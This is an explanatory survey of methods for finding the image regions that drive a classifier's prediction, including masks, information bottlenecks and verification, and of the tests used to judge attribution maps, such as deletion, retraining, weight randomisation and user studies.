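Testing the smallest parts first helps if the responsible part is very small. Testing all 1.9 million ways to choose 5 of the 49 cells takes about half an hour at the same speed. But testing all 8.2 billion ways to choose 10 takes 95 days, and on the finer grid even 5 cells take almost four weeks.

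A problem with many candidates can still be easy. If the class score were a weighted sum of the cells, the program could calculate how much each cell adds relative to the baseline, then keep cells in order of contribution, largest first, until the score was high enough. On the finer grid, this would take about 200 runs.

The shortcut fails when cells interact. Suppose a classifier answers "elephant" only if the picture shows at least one feature from every pair in a long list, such as trunk or ear, and ear or tusk. The smallest sufficient part is then the smallest set that contains at least one member of every pair. This is the vertex cover problem, and no known method solves every case without the running time growing extremely fast as the list gets longer. A simple method does always find a set at most twice the smallest size. For classifiers in general, there is probably no fast method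 with even a much weaker guarantee.

### What the hardness results cover

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies Boolean circuits, which are classifiers built from "and", "or" and "not" operations, with inputs and an answer that are all 0 or 1. ReLU features can compute all three operations, so Boolean circuits are special cases of neural networks. A method that worked for every neural network would have to work for them too.

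Their definition of a sufficient part uses random replacements instead of a single baseline. A program holds the inputs in a set $S$ at their actual values and fills in the rest with random 0s and 1s. The set is $\delta$-relevant if the answer stays the same with probability at least $\delta$:

$$P\big(\Phi(y) = \Phi(x) \,\big|\, y_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta$$

Here $\Phi$ is the classifier, $x$ is the input to explain and $y$ is the partly random copy. One of the circuits in the paper outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ is 0. Suppose all three inputs are 1, so the output is 1.

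| Inputs held at 1 | Chance that the answer stays 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| $x_1$ | 3/4 |
| $x_3$ | 1/4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 |

With $\delta = 0.7$, holding $x_1$ alone is enough, while $\delta = 0.9$ requires holding both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Holding $x_3$ as well as $x_1$ lowers the chance of getting the same prediction from 3/4 to 1/2, so a program can't rely on holding more of the input to raise that chance.

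Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a $\delta$-relevant set of a given size exists is extremely hard (NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete) for any $\delta$ from 1/2 up to but not including 1. Many hard problems are in the class NP, which means a proposed solution is quick to check. Here the check is also hard, because it requires counting how many of an enormous number of fillings leave the answer unchanged.

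Sampling makes the check easy if the threshold can be approximate. Suppose a program must accept sets with a chance of at least 0.9 and reject those below 0.8, and may do either in between. With 220 random fillings, it decides correctly at least two times out of three, and more fillings make it more reliable. Choosing which set to check remains hard.

Even approximating the smallest size is hard. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, no fast algorithm can always get within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of it, where $d$ is the number of inputs. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $d$. The result assumes that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe and which means that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm. Keeping the entire input gets within a factor of $d$. With 50,176 inputs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor in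 the theorem is about 17,000. The theorem is about growth as $d$ increases, not any particular $d$, but this number gives an idea of how weak a guarantee it rules out.

The proof uses a classifier built around a standard logic problem with no known fast solution: deciding whether any setting of some switches makes a formula true. Each switch has its own inputs, say ten of them, and is on only if they are all 1. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all of a very large number of extra inputs are 1.

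Every input is 1 in the case to explain. Holding a switch's ten inputs at 1 turns it on. Leaving them random almost certainly turns it off, because the chance that all ten are 1 is only 1 in 1,024. So if the puzzle has a solution, holding a fairly small set of inputs fixed keeps the answer at 1 nearly every time. If it has no solution, the set has to include almost all of the extra inputs. An algorithm that could distinguish these two possibilities would also solve the puzzle.

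*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) extended this result to a much simpler kind of model. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a tree has 10,000 inputs, and either some set of 10 inputs preserves the answer at least 75% of the time, or no set of fewer than 9,990 preserves it even 25% of the time. Kozachinskiy's theorem implies that no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish such cases as trees grow, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. A program can easily check a given set by adding up the probabilities of the tree's branches, so the difficulty lies in choosing the set.

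These worst-case results rule out an algorithm that succeeds on every circuit or tree, but VGG-19 may be easier than the classifiers in the proofs. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that people routinely solve many problems that are NP-hard in general. Their definition also fills the gaps with independent random values, which would look like static in a photograph. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) still describes the complexity of explanation tasks as poorly understood.

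### Optimising a mask

In practice, researchers usually give up on a guaranteed smallest part. They let each value of a mask vary between 0 and 1, so that a program can improve the mask gradually by following the gradient. Fong and Vedaldi described two versions of the task in 2017. The "deletion game" looks for a small region whose removal lowers the class score, and the "preservation game" looks for a small region that keeps it high:

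$$\text{deletion:}\;\; \min_m\; \lambda \sum_i (1-m_i) + P_c(x_m) \qquad\quad \text{preservation:}\;\; \min_m\; \lambda \sum_i m_i - P_c(x_m)$$

Here $x_m$ is the photograph with the mask applied, $P_c$ is the class score after softmax, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each deleted or preserved pixel. Deletion searches for a part that is close to necessary for the prediction, while preservation searches for a part that is sufficient for it.

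Without further constraints, the program tends to produce masks that exploit quirks of the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky and left unchanged the pole that the network was supposed to recognise. Both masks lowered the score as required, but neither did so by removing the object.

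A program searching for the responsible part can change the score without removing anything recognisable, because many tiny effects add up. Suppose that changing one mask value by 0.05 changes the raw score by only 0.00005, up for some pixels and down for others. A program that picks the right direction for each of 50,176 pixels can change the score by about 2.5. Attackers create adversarial examples in much the same way. Masking with constant colours or noise causes more artefacts than masking with blur, because it allows sharper contrasts.

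Fong and Vedaldi limit the problem with a coarse mask. The program optimises a grid of 28 by 28 values and enlarges it eightfold, so each value controls a block of about 64 pixels. If the effects of neighbouring pixels have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total change in the example falls to about a tenth. The program also uses a total-variation penalty and random jitter, as feature inversion does. Here the penalty applies to the mask, and the jitter is up to three pixels.

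To check the masks, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, turned them into all-or-nothing shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs. The class scores fell quickly whether the masks applied blur, noise or a constant colour, even though the search for the masks had used only blur. Masks that depended on fine artefacts would probably not have lowered the scores this way.

These constraints also limit what the method can find. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that it failed to highlight very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties for area and roughness. The penalties suit evidence that forms compact blobs, but a network could rely on thin lines or scattered pixels instead.

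### Fixing the area in advance

The result still depends on how heavily the objective weights area and smoothness against the score. Fong and colleagues removed most of this dependence in 2019 by choosing the area first. For each area $a$, given as a share of the image, their program looks for

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m} \; S_c(x_m) \quad \text{with} \quad \text{mean}(m) = a \;\text{ and }\; m \text{ sufficiently smooth}$$

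where $S_c$ is the raw class score. It tries areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% and reports the smallest one at which the masked photograph scores at least as high as the original.

To fix the mask's area, the program sorts the mask's values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, where the share of ones equals the chosen area. For a mask of five cells with an area of 40%, the target is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. If the sorted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.06. Giving this penalty a large weight forces the mask to the chosen area and pushes its values towards 0 or 1.

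The program makes the mask smooth by placing a soft-edged disc around each active point of a coarse grid. Each pixel takes the highest value of any disc that covers it. Ordinary blurring would average the values instead, which would weaken small regions and leave them half-masked. With the discs, an active point keeps its full value, but the mask can't change more sharply than the edge of a disc. This prevents pixel-sized artefacts but also limits how small a detail the mask can isolate.

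Fong and colleagues call the result an "extremal perturbation" because no smaller mask of the permitted kind should reach the same score. This is true only if the search found the best mask for every area. But the search tests only six areas, and the 1,600 gradient steps it takes for each don't guarantee the best mask. The reported mask is therefore the smallest one found, and a smaller one might reach the same score.

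The masked photograph may not keep the original prediction, because the program compares only the raw score of one class. If the raw score for "African elephant" stays the same but the score for "zebra" rises above it, the photograph passes the test even though the network now predicts "zebra".

In one photograph of a porcupine, a mask that kept about 15% of the image scored higher than the entire photograph. Either the surroundings had been lowering the score, or the program had found a mask shape that the network happened to respond to. The score alone is not enough to tell which.

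Fong and colleagues also checked whether larger masks always scored at least as high as smaller ones, up to the area at which the original score was reached. This held for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation photographs, and they conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. However, photographs that reach the original score with an area of 5 or 10% can't fail the test, because there is at most one smaller mask to compare, which must have scored lower. Fong and colleagues don't report how many photographs this applies to.

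### Replacing features with noise

Masks say how much of each pixel to keep, but a mask value of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the information gets through. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, instead measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Their method leaves the photograph alone and adds noise to the features of an intermediate layer. For each feature $R$, it passes on

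$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with the same mean and spread as the feature normally has. The feature passes unchanged if $\lambda$ is 1, and only noise passes if $\lambda$ is 0. The program then adjusts the values of $\lambda$ to minimise the classification error plus $\beta$ times the total information let through.

The information estimate compares the distribution of $Z$, given the actual feature, with the distribution of pure noise. If $r$ is the feature's distance from its mean in standard deviations, the estimate for one feature works out to

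$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1}{2}\right] \text{ bits}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, passing on a feature at its mean takes 0.46 bits, one that is one standard deviation away takes 0.64, and one that is three away takes 2.08. Unusual features therefore take more bits, and the program keeps them only if they help the classification enough. Adding up the bits over all channels at each position and enlarging the grid gives the attribution map. In an example with monkeys in a tree, the faces get up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree gets almost none.

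The estimate can be too high but not too low. If a region gets exactly zero bits, the network can make its prediction without information from that region's features. But Schulz and colleagues add that the network might still use this information when there is no noise. With the "trunk or ear" classifier, for example, the program could let the trunk through and give the ear zero bits. A high number of bits gives no similar guarantee, since the estimate may be too high.

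The guarantee also applies to positions in a layer, not to pixels. The receptive field of a feature at the position of the monkey's face may include part of the tree, so the tree's pixels can influence the prediction even if the features at the tree's position get no bits.

This search can also produce artefacts. Pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time ignore some positions, and the program learns to save bits there, which leaves a grid pattern in the map. Schulz and colleagues prevent this by blurring the mask at every step of the search. They note that blurring the finished map would not have the same effect, because blurring during the search also averages the gradients of neighbouring positions.

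The map also depends on the weight $\beta$. If $\beta$ is very high, the program discards everything, the map becomes uniform and the probability of the correct class falls to 0. At the settings Schulz and colleagues use, the probability usually ends up close to 1, even if it started lower. They take this as a sign that the noise removed only evidence against the class. When the probability rises, the map shows what supports a more confident prediction than the one the network made.

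The search is quick because it takes only 10 steps on 10 noisy copies of the photograph, or 100 runs of the network. A second network, trained to predict the values of $\lambda$ directly, avoids a new search for each photograph.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) argues that enlarging a map from a deep layer only approximates the information in the pixels. Enlarging also works only for convolutional networks, whose grids still correspond to positions in the image. The paper's method, InputIBA, places a bottleneck on the input and tries to pass only the input information that corresponds to the predictive deep features, so the map has as many positions as the input. The paper also introduces a score for how fine-grained the maps are, but the score is based on locating objects, which again measures plausibility more than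 faithfulness.

### Sufficient pixels that people can't read

Smoothness constraints rule out scattered pixels from the start. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) searches without this restriction for "sufficient input subsets", sets of unmodified pixels that keep a network's prediction confident when all other pixels are masked.

Backward selection is a simple way to find a subset of pixels that is enough to produce the prediction. It starts with the whole image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the class score least, as long as the score stays above a threshold. Trying every remaining pixel at every step takes up to about 525,000 runs of the classifier for a 32 by 32 pixel photograph from CIFAR-10. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph from ImageNet would take up to about 1.26 billion, so a new method, Batched Gradient SIS, was developed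 for more complex datasets.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 made confident predictions even with 95% of the image masked. People could not make out any meaningful features in the roughly 51 pixels that remained. The paper uses the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in such pixels.

Such a subset may fail to explain the prediction. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 of 1,024 pixels, so a search might find some that produce a confident prediction by chance, even in a network that normally recognises whole objects. The masked image is also unlike ordinary training data. Even if the 51 pixels are sufficient, the network may have used other pixels to classify the full photograph, as the "trunk or ear" classifier does.

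On ImageNet, pixels near the border of the image were enough to train and test a classifier. This makes it harder to dismiss the patterns as accidents of the search, because an accidental weakness of one trained network would not help a new network classify photographs outside its training set. The paper concludes that the patterns are real regularities of the benchmark, which by themselves allow high test accuracy. A network that learns them may still fail on photographs from elsewhere.

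A sufficient subset therefore correctly identifies pixels that produce the classifier's answer on their own. When those pixels look meaningless, the fault may lie with the classifier rather than the explanation. The subset still doesn't show that the classifier relied on only those pixels in the full photograph. The paper reports that combining several networks and randomly masking inputs both help reduce overinterpretation.

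Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts reveal something about a network, but they want to describe its behaviour under normal conditions, so they use smooth masks to suppress the artefacts. If a classifier relies on scattered pixels, a smooth mask can hide that flaw by showing a reassuring blob over the animal in the image.

### Explanations with a proof

None of these searches proves that a part is sufficient beyond the replacements tested. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses neural network verification to prove sufficiency over a whole range of replacements. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's answer stays the same for every input in a given range. Here, the range contains all images in which the chosen pixels keep their exact values and every other pixel changes by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.

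The standard method starts with all pixels fixed and frees them one at a time, beginning with those the network is least sensitive to. If the verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same, the pixel remains free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again. One pass through the pixels produces a "minimal" explanation, in which no single pixel can be freed without losing the guarantee.

A minimal part isn't always the smallest one. Suppose a classifier labels an image "elephant" if it shows a trunk, or if it shows both an ear and a tusk. A program that frees the trunk first must then keep the ear and the tusk, and the result is minimal even though the trunk alone would have been enough. Settling for a minimal part instead of the smallest reduces the number of tests from one per subset of pixels to one per pixel. But each test can still be very slow, because verifying a neural network is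 NP-complete.

Bassan and colleagues speed up the tests by merging features that behave alike, which makes the network smaller. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that is guaranteed to contain the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, the proof also holds for the original network.

In a simplified example, a network has three inputs and two classes. With only the first input free to vary, the merged network gives ranges of 12 to 28 for class 1 and 31 to 59 for class 2, so the prediction must be class 2. When the second input is also free, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap and so don't settle the prediction. The program then undoes some of the merging, and the ranges narrow to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. These don't overlap, which proves that fixing the third input is enough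 to guarantee class 2.

When the ranges overlap, the program also looks for an image that might change the answer and tests it on the original network. If the answer changes, the pixel has to stay fixed. If not, the program undoes more of the merging, starting with 10% of the original features and adding another 10% each time.

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on 100 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The times are averages per image.

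| Dataset | Pixels per image | Weights in the network (approx.) | Time with the original network | Time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 400,000 | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 4.2 million | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 600,000 | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |

These networks and images are much smaller than those in the ImageNet experiments. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification doesn't yet scale to the most advanced models, though they expect their method to benefit as verifiers improve.

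They also tested two methods that don't provide proofs, Anchors and an earlier version of the search for sufficient input subsets. At most 25% of the subsets from either method met the verified standard, and on CIFAR-10 only 3% and 0% did. This comparison favours the verified method, because the three methods test different things. A subset can preserve the answer when a baseline replaces the other pixels and still fail when an adversary chooses tiny changes to those pixels. A verified subset can also fail when the other pixels are covered with grey, because the proof doesn't cover changes that large.

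The permitted changes are very small. $\epsilon$ is 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB, and 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because that network was not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.001 is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Even so, when Bassan and colleagues stopped the search at a time limit, the explanations for CIFAR-10 contained an average of 308 of the 1,024 pixels.

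Such an explanation mainly shows which pixels must stay fixed to keep small disturbances from changing the prediction. If no disturbance of this size anywhere in the image could change the network's prediction, the program could free every pixel, and the explanation would be empty even though the network had used the image to recognise the elephant.

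## How can an extracted region be tested?

A search for the part of an input that produced a prediction always returns some region, and there is usually no known correct answer to check it against. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if researchers knew which inputs were important to a model, they wouldn't need to estimate them. The weights contain the network's whole computation, but they don't directly show which regions mattered.

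A classifier may rely on something outside the object, such as the spoon in the chocolate sauce photograph, so comparing a map with a person's outline of the object can't show whether the map is correct. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, by removing the highlighted pixels, randomising the network's weights, planting evidence in a known place, or asking people to predict the network's answers.

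### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two measures that need no annotations. For deletion, a program replaces pixels with a constant value, a few at a time, starting with those that score highest in the attribution map. After each step it records the probability of the predicted class, which should fall quickly if the map is right. For insertion, the program starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, and the probability should rise quickly.

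The area under the curve turns each test into one number. Suppose two maps of the elephant photograph give these probabilities for "African elephant" during deletion:

| Share of pixels deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The area between two columns is the width, 0.25, times the average of the two probabilities. Map A gets 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.21, and map B gets 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.51. A lower area is better for deletion, so map A does better. The total area is the average probability over the whole deletion. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels have to be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird. This interpretation is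 exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the measures to test their method, RISE, which dims random parts of a photograph thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the class probability high. On ImageNet with ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The four methods they compared ranked in the same order on both measures, with both ResNet50 and VGG16. The deletion test somewhat favours RISE, because the test and the method replace pixels with the same constant value, but RISE also came first on insertion, which uses blur.

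A half-deleted photograph is unlike the training images, so the predicted probability may change because of the damage rather than the missing evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region inserted onto a plain canvas for a balloon. Starting from a blurred image makes this less likely, so they use blur for the insertion test. They don't use it for the deletion test because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

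These choices can change which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) scored attribution methods with nine baselines, using 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer, and found deletion too dependent on the baseline to be reliable. It found the same for a ResNet50. Insertion depended less on the baseline, though this advantage was smaller on the transformer. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-colour and blurred baselines, which avoids relying on one choice but can hide disagreements between them.

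The order of removal can also change which method scores better. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tested a vision transformer by setting the 196 patches of each image to zero one by one. When the most important patches were removed first, a lower area was better, and AGCAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, BiCAM (0.161 against 0.165). When the least important were removed first, a higher area was better, and BiCAM scored 0.548 against AGCAM's 0.530. The paper subtracts one area from the other, which puts BiCAM ahead overall.

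The difference combines two tests. Removing the most important patches first roughly tests whether they are necessary. Removing the least important first tests whether the remaining patches are sufficient, and it leaves the same regions in place as insertion does (*READ*, 2026). *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) objects that deletion gives the wrong result when either of two inputs is enough for the prediction. With the "trunk or ear" classifier, deleting the trunk first doesn't change the prediction, so the test counts the trunk as unimportant.

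Some networks allow a region to be removed from the input instead of replaced. *READ* explains video models that process a clip as a sequence of tokens, and it tests its maps both by replacing regions with the clip's average and by leaving out their tokens. Leaving out tokens requires no baseline, but it shortens the sequence, which could itself affect the model.

Researchers have also begun to optimise for the test itself. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that searches for the ranking with the best insertion and deletion areas. The method is therefore designed to score well on the test, and the paper also uses a separate measure, the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

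Deleting pixels could show whether a region found by feature inversion matters specifically to one class. Matching features at pool5 ranks the pixels the same way for every class. A researcher could delete pixels in that order and plot the raw scores for "African elephant" and "zebra". If both scores fell together, the region would contain evidence for both animals and wouldn't explain why the network preferred one.

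### Removing pixels and retraining

Removing pixels can lower a classifier's accuracy because evidence is lost or because the altered image is unlike the images it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate these effects. The test replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image doesn't supply.

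A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs was right 76.68% of the time. When a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

Testing a ranking of inputs without retraining the model can make a bad ranking look good. Hooker and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried information. They deliberately ranked those 4 last, then removed inputs in ranked order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would for a good ranking, but when they retrained the model it stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

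On three large collections of photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking or a simple edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, didn't help either. Two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, measures how much the gradients vary across the copies.

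The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network isn't the one that needs explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The result is harder to interpret if accuracy does not drop. Zhou and colleagues imagine a network that uses only $x_1$, and a second network that is retrained without $x_1$ and does equally well using $x_2$. The test would then reject a map that correctly marked $x_1$. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

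The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map outlines an elephant precisely, removing the elephant leaves a grey elephant-shaped hole, and a new network could learn to recognise the hole. A map's smoothness also affects its score. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* found that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than its own more detailed maps. Smoothing the detailed maps removed most of the difference. Removing scattered pixels probably reduces accuracy less because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

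Guided feature inversion might do well on this test simply because its maps are smooth. Making maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at 8 seconds each, would also take about 119 days on one graphics processor, before any retraining. A good result would show that the method finds regions that are informative about the classes, but not that VGG-19 used a particular region in a particular photograph.

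### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They first replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, they compared maps at 17 stages. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised the labels and does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

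The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, whose maps largely redraw the image, and its combination with Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps looked much the same however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps with the output of an edge detector, which can convincingly outline a bird without any trained network.

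For integrated gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. A person could still make out the bird after several stages of randomising the weights, and the rank correlation between the attributions stayed high when their signs were ignored. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. If the baseline is black, black background pixels get zero attribution whatever the weights are, so the bird's outline remains visible even after the signs have become meaningless.

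Later researchers disputed what passing or failing proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed. A method can evidently respond to what the network learned in one task while appearing not to in another. In a picture of a single object, a trained network and an edge detector may highlight the same thing for different reasons.

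Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is right. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map could then change because it got noisier, whether or not it was right before. The controls in *READ* include a map of random scores that doesn't depend on the weights, so it stays the same and fails. But if a program drew new random scores for each network, the maps would change completely and pass.

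*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight test on a transformer designed to be interpretable. The maps changed considerably, though they were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses, but the test only shows that the maps depend on the weights.

Randomising the fully connected layers can't change a reconstruction from pool5 or the first-stage mask of guided feature inversion, since neither involves those layers. The test is therefore informative only for the second-stage maps. If they barely changed, they couldn't explain the choice of class.

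### Planting the evidence

Another approach is to control what the network can learn, so that the correct region is known in advance. Zhou and colleagues began with photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so a bird's appearance gave no clue to its label. They then altered part of every image that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. A network can achieve much better than 50% accuracy on new images only by using the alteration, so an attribution map should put nearly all its weight on the altered area.

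Researchers trained 100 ResNet-34 networks using five kinds of image alteration: blurring, brightness changes, hue shifts, pixel noise and watermarks. Seventy percent of the networks classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, performed best of five attribution methods. On average, it placed 69% of its attribution in altered areas that covered 40% of the image. Randomly scattered scores would place 40% there, and a perfect map close to 100%.

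The methods also tended to find a watermark more easily than its absence, although a network can correctly use either, since images without a watermark belong to the other class. To make the test fair, Zhou and colleagues counted attribution as correct anywhere a watermark could have been. The methods did not reliably find faint alterations either, which are the ones a developer is most likely to need help finding.

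Random labels matter because a network doesn't always use a cue that is available to it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained networks on images designed to make some features more important than others, and found that some methods often highlighted unimportant ones. Zhou and colleagues object that the design didn't guarantee which features were important, because a network trained to recognise backgrounds could ignore an object that happened to match the label.

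Tests in which the correct region is known for certain use an unusual classifier. A network that relies on one watermark may be easier to explain than VGG-19, which has to distinguish 1,000 classes using many overlapping cues. Poor results on the watermark network are still worrying, since a method that misses the only useful evidence gives little reason to trust it elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method on a network with a known cue before using it to interpret the network of interest.

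In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove a beak, they could render the bird without it instead of covering it with a grey patch. They also included incomplete birds in the training images, so that test images with missing parts would resemble the training data. They took the drop in the raw class score when a part is removed as that part's true importance.

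In a test of 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including some with the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the methods were often good at finding the important areas, but all were weak at ranking the parts by importance. How the methods compared with each other also changed from one network to another, so the best method on VGG16 may not be the best on a transformer.

Removing one part at a time has the same flaw as deletion when either of two parts is enough to produce the prediction. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately, and that rendered birds don't fully represent natural images. *AttributionLab* (2023) similarly uses a fully synthetic setting, which guarantees a valid test but may look primitive compared with real networks.

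Planted evidence would be a hard test for guided feature inversion with a blurred baseline, because blurring largely preserves a shifted hue or a change in brightness and hardly alters a patch that is already blurred. The mask could then leave out the patch with little effect on the prediction, even if the network used nothing else. A watermark should be easier to find, unless it is too thin for the 14-by-14 grid.

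### Asking people to predict the classifier

None of these tests measures whether a correct region helps anyone. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether attribution maps helped people learn how a classifier behaves. The study recruited 1,150 participants online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. Showing maps for the new images could have given away the answers.

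In one task, a classifier separated huskies from wolves partly by the snow or grass in the background. In the last session, people predicted its answers correctly 62.9% of the time if they had trained without maps and 84.1% of the time if they had seen Grad-CAM maps. In another task, the classifier distinguished two families of leaves that look alike to most people. People's accuracy in predicting its answers was 78.6% without maps and 86.3% with SmoothGrad. The last task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had misclassified. No method significantly improved people's predictions in that task.

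Colin and colleagues think the foxes were difficult because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. A highlighted ear doesn't show whether the classifier responds to its shape, its size or its colour. In support of this, they found maps less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Deletion scores didn't predict usefulness. If anything, the methods with the best scores were among the least useful, though the comparison covers only six methods on three tasks.

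A test like this measures usefulness, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness. A correct map can still fail because people can't work out the rule behind it. The result also depends on who takes part, and Colin and colleagues note that the best explanation for a novice may not suit an expert.

Recent studies with people are smaller or give participants an easier task. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts working with a model reached 75% accuracy without attribution maps and 81.7% with them, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09). In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings measure opinions, so a map that looks clean but is wrong could still be rated highly.

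*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 participants to guess which of two objects in a picture a map referred to, if either. This tests whether people can read the map, but a readable map may still misrepresent the model. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues more broadly that current benchmarks can't check whether a map answers the question the user had in mind. For example, "why an elephant and not a zebra?" requires a different map from "why an elephant?"

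The study by Colin and colleagues could easily include regions from feature inversion. Participants would see each photograph with either its feature inversion region or a region of equal size from another method, and then predict VGG-19's answers for new photographs. The fox results suggest that the feature inversion regions would help most when the evidence is in an unexpected place, such as the background, and least when two classes differ in the fine detail of the same part.

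### Do the tests agree?

The best-known methods rank differently from test to test. In the table, a map "helps" if people who trained with it did significantly better than people who trained without one.

| Method | Map changes with random weights or labels | Retraining test | Helps with huskies and wolves | Helps with leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | yes | no better than random | no | yes |
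| Integrated gradients | signs change, outline stays | no better than random | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | yes (labels) | no better than random | yes | yes |
| Grad-CAM | yes | not in Hooker and colleagues' test | yes | no |
| Guided backpropagation | no | no better than random | not tested | not tested |

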